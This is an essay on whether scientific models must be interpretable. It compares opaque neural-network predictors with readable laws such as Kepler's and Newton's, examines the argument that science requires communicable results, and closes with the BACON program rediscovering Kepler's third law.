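# Must a scientific law be interpretable? Explanation, understanding and communication in science

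## What does it mean to say that a scientific model must be interpretable?

A scientific model is a representation of some part of the world from which people can work out how that part behaves. It may be an equation, a diagram, a miniature bridge or a computer program. For most of the history of science, researchers could read the models they used. The symbols in an equation stood for named quantities, and anyone with the right training could follow how a result came out. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit data, can produce models that researchers cannot read in this way. For example, AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and its public database covers more than 200 million of them, but nobody has a complete account of why it works so well, as King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*.

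Some researchers hold that even an accurate model is not scientific knowledge until other researchers can read it, use it in argument and criticise it. They call this requirement interpretability, the degree to which a trained person can explain what a model means and why it gives its results. The requirement matters most in equation discovery, the automated search for readable equations that describe data, because there it determines what counts as a discovery. However, many working scientists use unreadable models every day and consider the results science.

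### Four ways to predict a planet

An astronomer who wants to know where Venus will be next year may need only an old table of its positions. Venus returns to nearly the same place among the stars every eight years, so a careful record of one cycle gives a fairly good forecast of the next. From the table, the astronomer learns where Venus has been and that its positions repeat.

A neural network can do much better. It is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes until the outputs match the examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it only the successive positions of the planets and their sun. On systems outside the training data,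 its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a reader learns almost nothing from the parameters, a list of numbers that would take about three and a half years to read aloud at one per second.

Johannes Kepler's third law, from the early seventeenth century, is the short equation D³/P² = k, where D is a planet's average distance from the sun, P is the time it takes to orbit the sun once, and k is the same number for every planet. If D is measured in units of the Earth's distance and P in years, k is 1. A planet four times as far out as the Earth must then take eight years to complete an orbit, since 4³ and 8² are both 64. A reader can check this by hand, apply the law to a planet that nobody had seen when Kepler wrote, and say exactly what observation would count against it. However, the law does not explain why distance and time are related in this way.

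Isaac Newton's theory explains why Kepler's law holds. In this theory, the sun pulls on a planet at distance D with a force GMm/D², where M is the sun's mass, m is the planet's mass and G is a constant of nature. Keeping the planet on a circular path of radius D takes a force of 4π²mD/P². Equating the two forces cancels m and leaves D³/P² = GM/4π², which is Kepler's law with an explanation of k. All the planets share one value of k because it doesn't depend on their masses. It does depend on the sun's mass, so the moons of Jupiter must share a different value, and astronomers can calculate Jupiter's mass by timing them. Newton's theory also shows that Kepler's law is slightly inaccurate. The planet pulls on the sun too, so strictly M should be M + m, which shifts k by about a tenth of a per cent for Jupiter.

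All four can forecast a position. Someone who judged them only by their forecasts might well rank the network above Kepler, and could not see what Newton added.

### The vocabulary

The table, the network, Kepler's equation and Newton's theory all count as models here. A predictor is a model that people value only for the accuracy of its outputs. The word describes how a model is used, so an astronomer who wants only next year's positions from Newton's theory is using it as a predictor. A law is a general statement, often an equation, of how quantities are related across many cases. Langley (2024), in *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery*, lists Kepler's laws among the classic examples and distinguishes laws, which summarise observations, from the models that mature sciences then use to explain them.

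An explanation is an answer to why something happens. Philosophers usually contrast it with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* calls "mere description". Kepler's third law is easy to read but is a description in this sense, so a model can be interpretable without explaining anything.

A person or community understands something when they grasp how and why it happens, and they show this understanding in what they can do, such as calculating Jupiter's mass. Strevens (2024) points out in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* that having a correct explanation is not enough for understanding. A student may recite Newton's formula correctly without being able to tell which situations it covers. For Strevens, grasping a property that figures in an explanation largely means being able to recognise instances of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry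 on understanding traces the idea that understanding requires grasping to Aristotle, for whom the highest kind of knowledge required a grasp of a thing's cause.

A process is opaque to a person at a particular time if, given that person's nature, they cannot know everything about it that bears on whether its result is right. Ratti (2026) quotes this standard definition, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. A process can be opaque without being secret. Vafa and colleagues could look up every parameter of their network, but in King's account a network spreads each concept over many parameters and uses each parameter for many concepts, so a single number seldom means anything by itself.

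In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) take it as an axiom that machine-learned models differ from classical ones only in size. Both kinds take in measurements, contain parameters fitted to data, and output predictions. If the axiom is right, interpretability comes in degrees, and a long enough equation could be uninterpretable too.

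### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

Researchers can build a model to be intelligible from the start, or they can study a finished opaque model from outside. Gambhir and colleagues call these approaches intrinsic and post-hoc. Newtonian gravity is an example of the first, because readers can understand it as it stands. A post-hoc method leaves the original model unchanged and produces a separate, simpler description of it. One common technique makes many small changes to one input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that holds near that input.

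A simple formula fitted to a model's outputs can mislead. Vafa and colleagues trained their network further so that it would output the gravitational force on each planet. They then applied symbolic regression, which fits data by searching over the form of a formula as well as its constants, to the network's outputs. This produced a different short formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is the mass of one of the two bodies, and three of the five left out the distance between the bodies. The method itself was sound, since the same regression recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The formulas are easy to read, but they describe the network's behaviour and are nonsense as statements about gravity. The network's near-perfect score on positions had not revealed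 this failure.

"Explanation" can thus mean explaining why the network gave a certain position or explaining why the planet goes there, and the two are easy to confuse. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two conditions that researchers commonly rely on when they use an explanation of a model to explain a phenomenon. The model must be reliable about the phenomenon, and the explanation must be faithful to the model. Faithfulness is hard to establish. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a discussion of opaque methods in astronomy, warns that a simple model which reproduces a black box's results shows only one way the box might work. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes that in many settings researchers should build readable models from the outset instead of using black boxes. She thinks they can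 usually do so with little loss of accuracy, given enough expertise in the subject.

A network's internal workings can still be orderly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the earlier failure to Vafa and colleagues' division of space into 7,000 bins along each axis, which made it hard for the network to learn which positions were close together. They used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to keep errors from accumulating. Given a long stretch of an orbit, a network then fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. Given only the immediate past, it formed internal quantities that corresponded to Newton's forces. The finding weakens any claim that networks can only fit curves, but it does not make them readable, because finding the forces took researchers who already knew Newton's law.

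### The claim

In *Automated Scientific Discovery* (2026), Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues survey programs that search for equations and robotic laboratories that run experiments on their own. They write in the introduction that the models produced by scientific discovery need to be "in principle interpretable". From this they conclude that the goal is to develop understanding rather than to optimise something, as one does when looking for a stronger material or a more potent drug. They explain in a footnote that a model researchers cannot communicate to their community "hardly qualifies as scientific", because science requires communication.

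The wording leaves several questions open. "In principle" allows for a model that nobody has yet deciphered, but leaves unspecified who must be able to interpret it and with what tools. If opacity is relative to a person and a time, as Humphreys holds, a network that nobody can interpret today may become interpretable with better tools in ten years, and it is unclear whether that makes it interpretable in principle now. "Hardly" is also weaker than "never". Finally, the main text refers to interpreting a model, while the footnote refers to communicating it. A laboratory can send a colleague all 109 million parameters in a few minutes, so communicating a model must mean more than sending it. The colleague must also be able to use the model, reason with it and criticize it. Langley sets a similar requirement when he says that discovery, unlike ordinary data mining, yields results in a notation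 that scientists already use among themselves.

The research that Kramer and colleagues go on to survey also counts against the strictest interpretation. They discuss neural operators, networks that learn to map one state of a physical system to the next, even though they say these abandon interpretability altogether. They also cite AlphaFold 2 as a program that has automated an important part of the discovery cycle. They most likely mean that scientists may use unreadable networks for much of their work, but that the law they arrive at must be one they can read.

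### Three readings

The sentence "scientific models must be interpretable" can be used to make claims of very different strength, so people who accept it may still disagree widely about what it requires.

On the constitutive reading, interpretability is part of what makes something scientific knowledge. An unreadable network doesn't qualify however well it predicts, just as a lucky guess isn't knowledge even when it is true. The footnote in Kramer and colleagues comes close to this view, as does a remark in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), which borrows the philosopher Mario Bunge's complaint that a theory of inputs and outputs alone has no "conceptual handles" for anyone to question or refute. When such a theory makes a wrong forecast, critics can't trace the error to a particular part of the model, so its makers can only optimise it again. Gambhir and colleagues go nearly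 as far in saying that models have little or no scientific value if people cannot even partly understand, validate or question them in the light of earlier knowledge. But this requirement is easy to meet, and they conjecture that any model with apparent scientific value must have something explainable or partly interpretable about it. If so, the requirement would exclude very little. Even AlphaFold gets some credit, because its design draws on the fact that parts of a protein which lie close together have correlated histories of mutation. To be a substantive requirement, the constitutive reading must specify how much of a model someone must be able to read.

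The aim reading is more modest. It makes understanding one of science's aims, alongside prediction and control, so an unreadable result can be knowledge without meeting all of those aims. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, defend a firm version, on which durable, collective human understanding is one indispensable aim. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They argue that people should use its answers, but that a world that relied on it would have knowledge while losing something else that science exists to provide. They would accept a treatment that works in clinical trials, both for use and for the scientific record, under the label "verified but not yet understood". General anaesthesia had that status for more than a century, and lithium still does. They concede that working to understand what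 already works takes effort away from finding new things. King, a co-author of the survey by Kramer and colleagues, writes in his own article that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. He also says there that neural networks express knowledge implicitly, which fits the aim reading better than it fits the footnote.

On the practical reading, interpretability is an advantage. A model may predict well because it has captured a real cause, because it has captured a stable correlation that nobody can explain, or because of an accident in its training data. King observes that tests on more data of the same kind may not distinguish these cases. Ratti gives the example of a network that sorts medical scans into cancer and non-cancer using a non-medical mark in the image. If the model is interpretable, a radiologist might notice the mistake before it affects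 a patient. How useful this is depends on the case and on what other checks are available.

One of these readings can be wrong without the others being wrong. For example, a single convincing case of scientific knowledge that nobody can read would refute the constitutive reading but not the other two. Experiments can test the practical reading most directly, since researchers can measure whether people with readable models catch more errors.

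Cancer research shows how someone can hold the practical reading and reject the constitutive one. To explain how a tumour arises, a biologist needs to see which genes and molecules act on which others. Ratti argues that the large machine-learning models of cancer genomics don't help with this, because nobody can translate the relations among their thousands of features into an organised mechanism. The same biologist may also want to sort tumours into molecular types. For this, Ratti says, it is enough to check the model's classes against clinical and laboratory measurements to see whether they pick out stable conditions. The biologist can prefer a readable classifier because its errors are easier to find, and still accept the opaque model's tumour types as a scientific result once they have passed those checks. Ratti also worries that biologists who set out to find mechanisms but rely on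 tools good at classifying may drift towards classification and end up ranking predictive accuracy above mechanisms, a worry that belongs to the aim reading.

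## Why should a law have to be communicable to a research community?

The one reason Kramer and colleagues give for their requirement is that science cannot do without communication. Concluding from this that an unreadable model is hardly scientific takes several steps, some weaker than others. Researchers who automate discovery have relied on this argument for about twenty-five years, mostly without spelling it out.

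### From a symposium title to a footnote

In March 2001, fifteen speakers met at Stanford University for a two-day symposium that Langley had organised. *Computational Discovery of Communicable Knowledge* (Dzeroski and Langley, 2001), a report on the meeting, says that the speakers concentrated on what their programs were searching for and what they had found, rather than on the algorithms. The tasks and methods varied widely, but the speakers shared a concern with knowledge in the formalisms that scientists and engineers use to communicate.

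The word "communicable" set this work apart from data mining, the search for patterns in large collections of data. Džeroski and Todorovski (2007) explain the contrast in their preface to *Computational Discovery of Scientific Knowledge*, a volume that grew out of the symposium. Discovery researchers wanted equations, structural models and reaction pathways. Data miners, even when they worked on astronomy or biology, used formats that artificial intelligence researchers had invented, such as decision trees (flow charts of questions that end in a prediction) and Bayesian networks (diagrams of which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached). These models could be highly accurate, but they were "not very communicable" because scientists did not know the formats. The editors nevertheless called the two kinds of work complementary.

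The editors, Džeroski and Todorovski, make this argument with Langley in the opening chapter. They argue that science is almost always a collective activity, although traditional accounts follow one person who observes nature, guesses at a law and tests it, and most discovery programs copy that picture. Their evidence is the weight that scientists place on journal articles and conference talks. Scientific knowledge must therefore be communicable. They decline to define the word, and say only that a contribution is more communicable if it uses an established formalism and connects with concepts that most researchers in the field already know.

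Takashi Washio and Hiroshi Motoda came closer to a definition in another chapter of the 2007 volume. They argue that a law must agree with both nature and the assumptions and operations that scientists use when they measure things. No law adds metres to kilograms, for instance, however well the sum fits the data. A less familiar constraint comes from the scale of measurement. The zero of the Celsius scale is a convention, so if a program found that the volume of a gas was proportional to its Celsius temperature, the proportionality would not hold in Fahrenheit. Washio and Motoda's program considers only equations that respect such constraints. This removes some formulas that would fail in a laboratory using different units or scales, but it does not ensure that anyone will understand the rest.

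Making a law easier to communicate can make it less accurate, as Schwabacher and Langley found in *Discovering Communicable Scientific Knowledge from Spatio-Temporal Data*. They worked with Earth scientists who used climate records to predict how much vegetation a satellite would detect in each part of the world. The scientists had already published a model with two linear formulas, one for warmer places and one for cooler ones, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measurements (1 would be perfect). A commercial program called Cubist reached 0.91, but it needed 41 rules, each with its own conditions and formula. The scientists were pleased with the higher correlation but had trouble interpreting the rules, some of which clearly made no sense. Schwabacher and Langley then made each rule cover a larger share of the data until only two were left. The correlation fell to 0.85,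 slightly below that of the model they had set out to improve. Cubist's two rules divided the world by rainfall, whereas the scientists had divided it by temperature, so a reader would get different accounts of what mattered from two readable models that fitted about equally well.

In 2024, Langley again distinguished scientific discovery from data mining, and he still placed decision trees and Bayesian networks with data mining. But the distinction was no longer sharp. He concedes in a footnote that methods associated with data mining sometimes help scientific discovery, and later in the same article he lists Bayesian networks among the formalisms researchers have used to model how genes regulate one another.

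By 2026 the claim had become stronger. Džeroski, who had co-written the symposium report and co-edited the 2007 volume, also co-wrote the survey by Kramer and colleagues. In 2007 communicability was a matter of degree, and less communicable models were a useful complement. In the survey's footnote it is close to a requirement for counting as science. Kramer and colleagues also have a practical reason for wanting communicability. They want discovery systems that run on their own but report in scientists' formalisms, so that people can give hints for the search, set its goals and fit the findings into larger theories. They know of few examples, among them Jan Żytkow's 1990 work connecting an equation-finding program to real electrochemistry experiments. The practical reason is a good one for wanting communicable results, but it does not show that other results fall outside science. That conclusion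 depends on the argument from communication.

### The argument in four steps

The footnote compresses a chain of reasoning that might be written out like this:

1. Science is a communal activity.
2. A result joins science only when other researchers can take it up, which means using it, building on it and criticising it.
3. Researchers can take up a model only if they can interpret it.
4. So a model that nobody can interpret is not yet part of science.

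The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

### Is science communal?

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic description of science as a communal institution in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He held that scientists share a set of norms. Under one norm, findings belong to the community, so a discoverer gets recognition for a result but has no right to keep it. Under another, which he called organised scepticism, the community examines every claim by logical and empirical standards before accepting it, whoever makes it. Because these are norms, a scientist who hoards data violates them but does not refute Merton's account.

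Philosophers had reached a similar view by thinking about error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who argued that human faculties are fallible and that only open criticism can assure people that their beliefs are justified. Charles Sanders Peirce thought that people could attain truth, but not as individuals. On both views, other people are part of how anyone comes to know something.

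The obvious counterexample is a scientist who tells nobody about a discovery. Henry Cavendish showed in the early 1770s that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance, more than a decade before Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published what is now called Coulomb's law. Cavendish left the work in his papers, and James Clerk Maxwell published it in 1879. It would be odd to say that Cavendish had discovered nothing until then. The opening chapter of Džeroski and Todorovski defines discovery as a change in what an individual scientist knows, which fits his case.

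Cavendish's case is a weaker objection than it seems, because his result was communicable all along. Maxwell could read the notebooks, follow the experiment and repeat it. The requirement is that others *could* take up a result, so an unpublished law meets it if others would be able to read it. A network might fail the requirement even if a thousand laboratories have downloaded it. The case does show that "scientific" can describe either what a person has found out or what a community has available, and the argument uses the second sense.

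### What does it take for a result to join?

A scientific result must at least be published. In *Public Knowledge* (1968), the physicist John Ziman asked for more. He proposed that science differs from other kinds of inquiry because it aims at a consensus of rational opinion over the widest possible field. If he is right, a researcher who is convinced of a result must still put it in a form that lets other competent people judge it and, if it is good, come to agree.

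In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino points out that data alone do not determine what they are evidence for. Scientists connect data to hypotheses through background assumptions. They may not notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, but critics who do not share it can expose it. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property that communities have in different degrees. It depends on whether a community has recognised places for criticism, has standards that critics can appeal to, changes its beliefs in response to criticism, and gives qualified people an equal hearing.

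Merton's norms and Longino's conditions set different requirements for someone who has trained an opaque network. Posting the network online satisfies Merton's norm that findings belong to everybody, but his norm of organised scepticism is harder to satisfy because a sceptic needs something to examine.

Working scientists fall well short of this picture. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they check only some results by repeating them and accept many others on trust. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim that a vaccine was linked to autism stood for twelve years before others debunked it. If a result joined science only after colleagues had examined it, much of the published literature would not yet be part of science. The second step is plausible only because it requires that others *can* take up a result. Wakefield's claim was open to criticism throughout, so his critics could eventually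 show what was wrong with it.

### Can people take up a model that they cannot read?

The argument is weakest here because a research community can take up a trained network in several ways. Anyone with a suitable computer can download one, run it, test it on new cases and train it further for their own purposes.

Researchers can also criticise a network whose parameters they cannot read. Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure of an earlier planetary network to the way its makers had divided space into bins. The makers had described this design decision in words, so Liu and colleagues did not need to read the network's 109 million parameters. Many of the assumptions that Longino worries about also enter a network through choices about data and design, which can be public even if the trained network is unreadable.

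Researchers in the Earth science project found an error in the data without reading the model. Schwabacher and Langley trained Cubist on the data from one year and tested the result on the next. Most pairs of years agreed well, but a model trained on 1984 had a correlation of only 0.80 on 1985, compared with 0.97 within its own year. When they plotted predicted against actual values, the points still lay along a line, but the line had shifted. They first suspected El Niño. The Earth scientists thought the change too sudden to be natural, and it turned out that someone had failed to apply a recalibration to the data for 1983 and 1984. The same test would have worked with an opaque network, because it only compared predictions with data, but interpreting the result took people who knew how much vegetation can change in a year.

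Outsiders cannot so easily check the reasoning inside a model. Konrad Hinsen, a computational biophysicist, gives an example in *Digital Scientific Notations as a Human-Computer Interface in Computer-Aided Research* (2018). In 1997 he wrote his own version of AMBER, a popular set of formulas and parameters for calculating the energy of a biological molecule from the positions of its atoms. The journal article and the public parameter files did not contain enough information, so he ran test calculations on other people's software and asked questions on mailing lists. He discovered that the energy depended on the order in which an input file listed the atoms. This makes no physical sense, since reordering the list does not change the molecule. To the best of his knowledge, no paper or manual mentions it. The feature was visible only in source code that nobody had peer reviewed, and colleagues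 often believed him only after they had checked for themselves.

The effect on a single calculation is very small, and Hinsen does not claim that it has spoiled any published result, although simulations of this kind can amplify small differences. But he thinks a reviewer would surely have objected if the feature had appeared in the article. Thousands of people could run the software without learning the assumptions built into it. He argues that publishing the code is only a first step towards making a computation open to checking, because a competent reader must also be able to follow the reasoning. He had a similar experience years later when he repeated a published simulation of small protein fragments and got very different structures. He could not find out why, and he doubts that a complete archive of the original software would have been enough.

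Hinsen also explains why reading is worthwhile even if experiments will eventually catch mistakes. Someone who redoes a calculation can find a missing factor of 2 much faster than someone who builds an apparatus to test the result. In a long chain of computation, such as one from raw genetic data to a prediction that a laboratory can test, a failed prediction may not show which step was wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karl Popper thought that scientists show each other's theories to be inadequate by pointing to failed observations or to conceptual inconsistencies. Scientists can fully use the first kind of criticism against a network, but they can hardly use the second, because nobody can state the network's content and so show that one part of it conflicts with another part or with an established theory.

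The third step is therefore false as stated. People can use, test and partly criticise a model without being able to interpret it, but they need interpretation to criticise what the model implies about the world and to combine that with their other knowledge. This need is decisive for a law, because a community cannot accept, dispute or extend a general statement if none of its members can tell what the statement is. The argument is much less convincing for a predictor, because others can use its outputs as they are.

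### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Another objection is that scientists themselves know a great deal that they cannot put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. Heidari and Mohseni cite him for the idea that science is a tradition that people carry, including skills they cannot fully write down. If such knowledge belongs to science, it seems unfair to exclude a network because nobody can state what it has learned.

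The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins's study of British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of carbon dioxide laser. Articles describing the laser were available, but he found no laboratory that had built a working one from published sources alone. The successful groups had been in personal contact with people who already had one, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff, though even this did not guarantee success. For example, the length of a wire between two components mattered, but at first the people with working lasers did not know this, so they could not have put it in an article.

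This rules out a strict reading of the requirement, that a result must be fully stated on paper. It is less helpful to defenders of opaque networks, because the laser builders' skill, though hard to transmit, did pass from person to person. A visitor could watch, ask, try and be corrected, and could later teach someone else. Everyone could also say what the laser was supposed to do and why it should work in principle. A network, by contrast, is trivial to copy, and the copy works the first time, but the new owner cannot learn from the old one what the network has picked up about the world, because the old owner does not know either.

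So communicability should include teaching by example as well as writing. It still requires that another person gain some competence, which copying a file perfectly does not achieve.

### Scientists already depend on what they do not understand

In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig described a problem with large experiments in particle physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each team member contributes expertise the others lack. One knows part of the apparatus, another can do a certain calculation, and none of them can evaluate the rest of the work. The team publishes a measurement, but no single person fully understands the evidence for it. Hardwig saw two ways to describe this and liked neither. Either the group knows the result although no member does, or a person can know something vicariously, without having the evidence.

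If that is normal science, relying on an opaque network may seem normal too. Heidari and Mohseni discuss this objection, including Ortmann's version, which holds that scientists may rely on AI once they have established that it is reliable. Their answer depends on what they think science is for. They define durable collective human understanding as a community's "shared grasp of how and why the world works". Members show this grasp when they explain, predict and contest claims. It is spread across the community, whose members maintain it by passing the ability on to newcomers.

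Hardwig's physicists satisfy that definition. Nobody has all the evidence, but for each part there is somebody the others can question and hold to account. If no human understands an AI's output, the community has nobody to question about it. Heidari and Mohseni say that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but that understanding is an aim of its own. They also draw on the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's warning that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything.

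The reply is persuasive about the physicists, but it may overstate how well the rest of science preserves understanding. Heidari and Mohseni consider the complaint that understanding is always being lost, since few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. They answer that when individuals stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers and teachers. AMBER seems to be an exception, and one that didn't involve AI. For years a widely used model contained an assumption that hardly anyone seems to have known about, and Hinsen could only speculate about who had made it and why. Research communities evidently tolerate some gaps like this and still count the work as science.

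Their second answer is stronger. People used earlier tools for particular steps and judged the results themselves, whereas AI can take over the whole cycle, including the criticism that would otherwise expose its errors. They compare this with the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s by using a computer to check more cases than any person could survey. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof or merely showed that the theorem was true. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the overall strategy and could understand both it and the program that checked the cases. So a community can accept a large part that nobody can read if it belongs to a plan that people can follow. This requirement is weaker than full readability, and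 probably closer to what scientists insist on in practice.

### What if the community includes machines?

The four steps don't require the researchers to be human. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* raises the possibility that AI systems will make discoveries in new kinds of mathematics that they can share with each other but cannot explain to people. Human attempts to understand might then only slow things down. As a small precedent, AI agents trained to cooperate have drifted from ordinary language towards their own codes. The article replies that, whatever status one gives such advances, physics would still need explicit theories that observation can refute. It adds that people might have trouble recognising that a significant discovery had occurred at all.

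Heidari and Mohseni argue that even if AI systems counted as members of the scientific community, their understanding would not add to human understanding, and science, on their account, serves human ends. A society can explain, predict and contest claims about its world only if people in it hold the understanding. Understanding that an AI system cannot pass to human inquirers is not spread across the community in the sense the definition requires.

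Heidari and Mohseni are more cautious about whether AI can be a member of the research community. Current AI systems stake no reputation on their claims, and nobody can sanction them as a profession sanctions its members. But communities have changed their membership rules before, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that it would be hard to refuse an AI that could answer for its claims. Even then, they say, people would need to check its work independently for as long as only other AI could confirm its reliability and aims.

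This position is coherent, but it rests on a premise that the argument from communication does not contain. If two AI systems can interpret, use and criticise each other's models, those models satisfy the first three steps, provided that "researchers" includes the systems. To exclude the systems, one has to claim that the purpose of science is human understanding. Somebody could accept everything that Merton and Longino say about criticism and still reject that claim. Kramer and colleagues refer in their footnote only to "a community of researchers", which leaves open whether AI systems count.

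### Readable to whom?

What one person can communicate to another depends on what both have learned. Hinsen (2016), in *Scientific notations for the digital era*, uses Newton's second law as an example. Physicists write it as F = m·a, which is shorthand for a sentence about the force on a point mass. To understand that sentence, a reader needs the concepts of force, mass and acceleration. Those rest on more basic concepts, including equality and multiplication, and ultimately on the concepts of everyday life. The five symbols contain almost none of this, so someone without the training can copy them perfectly without learning anything.

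Hinsen observes that in young fields different authors write the same thing in very different ways, and that they settle on a common notation as they come to agree on which concepts are useful. A new format may therefore be hard to communicate only because it is new. The preface of 2007 counts sets of rules as a data-mining format, for example, but Schwabacher and Langley chose Cubist's rules because the Earth scientists had already published a model of the same form, and two rules were few enough for those readers to take in. Decision trees were once classed with data mining too. Džeroski, in *Artificial Intelligence for Science*, still holds that AI should give scientists results that are easy to communicate, but he now lists small decision trees among the models that people can understand by inspection. Trees have not changed in the meantime, so presumably more scientists have learned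 to read them.

This gives defenders of neural networks some hope, because a community might learn to read those too. According to Hinsen, however, a person needs concepts to verify that a computation makes scientific sense, even though a computer needs none to apply an algorithm to data. Students learning to read F = m·a can be told what F stands for, but nobody can yet say what most of the numbers in a large network stand for. Researchers would have to find concepts that fit the network's inner workings before they could teach others the notation.

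Hinsen worries that scientists now choose notation to suit computers. They publish a growing share of what they know only as software and data files, in programming languages that few colleagues will ever read closely. Such knowledge escapes the critical discussion that is supposed to correct errors. Some of it would be interpretable if someone wrote it differently, so not every failure of communication is due to the model itself.

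### A community that enforces the demand

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, recently introduced a requirement of this kind. Every submission for 2027 must include a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules are experimental, and both authors and reviewers may still use AI.

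The rule fits a recommendation by Heidari and Mohseni. They argue that a community can see whether a researcher can answer for the work without AI, but not whether the researcher used AI in private. They would test this in talks, examinations and replies to reviewers. A video is a weaker test than these, since nobody can interrupt it with a question, and an author might rehearse an explanation that AI has written. It does at least put a person on record as claiming to understand the work, and it introduces colleagues to the paper.

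The committee requires the author to explain the proof, while the argument from communication is about what everyone else can do with a result. But an author who cannot explain a proof is unlikely to help others use its ideas. The rule does not imply that an unexplained theorem is false or unknown. If a computer has checked the proof, the theorem is proved, even if nobody explains it on video. STOC withholds a place in the conference, where researchers learn from each other's work and decide what to try next.

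## How does looking for a law differ from optimising?

The optimisation that Kramer and colleagues have in mind produces better materials and drugs. Training a network to predict as accurately as possible is also optimisation, but it produces a predictor. A chemist who studies how the yield of a reaction depends on temperature might look for the temperature that gives the highest yield, train a network to predict the yield, or look for a law that relates the two.

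### Three problems in symbols

The chemist may only want the highest yield. If x is the temperature and g(x) is the yield at that temperature, the problem is to find

x* = argmax g(x),

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes g(x) largest. The answer is a setting, such as 74 °C. Each value of g may cost an experiment, but the chemist never needs a formula for it. For a drug developer, x is a molecule, g(x) is its potency, and the answer is a molecule.

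Alternatively, the chemist may want to predict the yield at any temperature. Given a measured yield yᵢ at each of several temperatures xᵢ, the problem is to find

f* = argmin Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², over all functions f in F,

which is the function with the smallest total squared error. F can contain anything that a computer can represent, including very large networks, so the answer may be a file of parameters that nobody can read. A flexible enough function can pass through every point in the training data, so a careful chemist tests it on other measurements.

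If the chemist wants a law, the problem becomes

f* = argmin [Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λC(f)], over all formulas f in L.

L contains only formulas written in a language that scientists read, so the answer is an equation. C(f) measures the complexity of a formula, for example by counting its symbols, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a simpler formula. Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so many programs return a list of equations from short to long and let the user choose.

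The prediction problem and the law problem look alike, and they would be the same if L were as large as F and λ were zero. Any difference between them must therefore come from the choice of language L, the complexity penalty λ, or what people do with the answer.

### How BACON finds Kepler's third law

The first program to discover equations from data was Langley's BACON, which dates from 1977. It compares columns of numbers and builds new columns from them. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its three basic rules:

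- If X increases as Y increases, calculate the ratio X/Y.
- If X increases as Y decreases, calculate the product XY.
- If X is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

When two quantities grow together, dividing one by the other cancels some of the shared growth. When one grows as the other shrinks, multiplying them offsets some of the growth. Either step may bring the program closer to a column whose values don't change.

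The table below applies these rules to the distances and periods in Wolfram's *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (2019). D is the average distance from the sun in units of the Earth's distance, and P is the period in years. The last three columns are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.607 | 0.622 | 1.000 |
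| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 1.176 | 0.850 | 1.000 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.234 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.863 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P increase together, so BACON calculates D/P. This ratio falls from 1.607 to 0.439 while D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so BACON multiplies these as well and gets D³/P². These values are all nearly 1, so BACON proposes that D³/P² is constant.

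BACON can get this far with such simple rules because it treats calculated columns just like measured ones. It still has to search. For example, D²/P also rises with D, but dividing D²/P by D gives D/P, which is already in the table.

The result applies to planets outside the table. Saturn's distance is 9.537, so its period should be the square root of 9.537³, or 29.45 years, which agrees with observation to two decimal places.

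BACON needs a tolerance to decide what counts as nearly constant. According to Kramer and colleagues, the tolerance in this example reflects the measurement errors of the time. With modern figures, Jupiter's value of 1.001 differs from 1 mostly because Jupiter pulls on the sun, not because of measurement error. A tolerance of 1 per cent would hide this effect, and a much stricter one would make BACON reject Kepler's law and keep searching.

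Somebody also had to give BACON the two columns that mattered. People can find the law from those columns without knowing any astronomy. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the planetary data without labels or a source, and four of them found Kepler's relation using rules of thumb similar to BACON's. This relation between two unlabelled columns became a statement about planets only when somebody told them what the columns meant.

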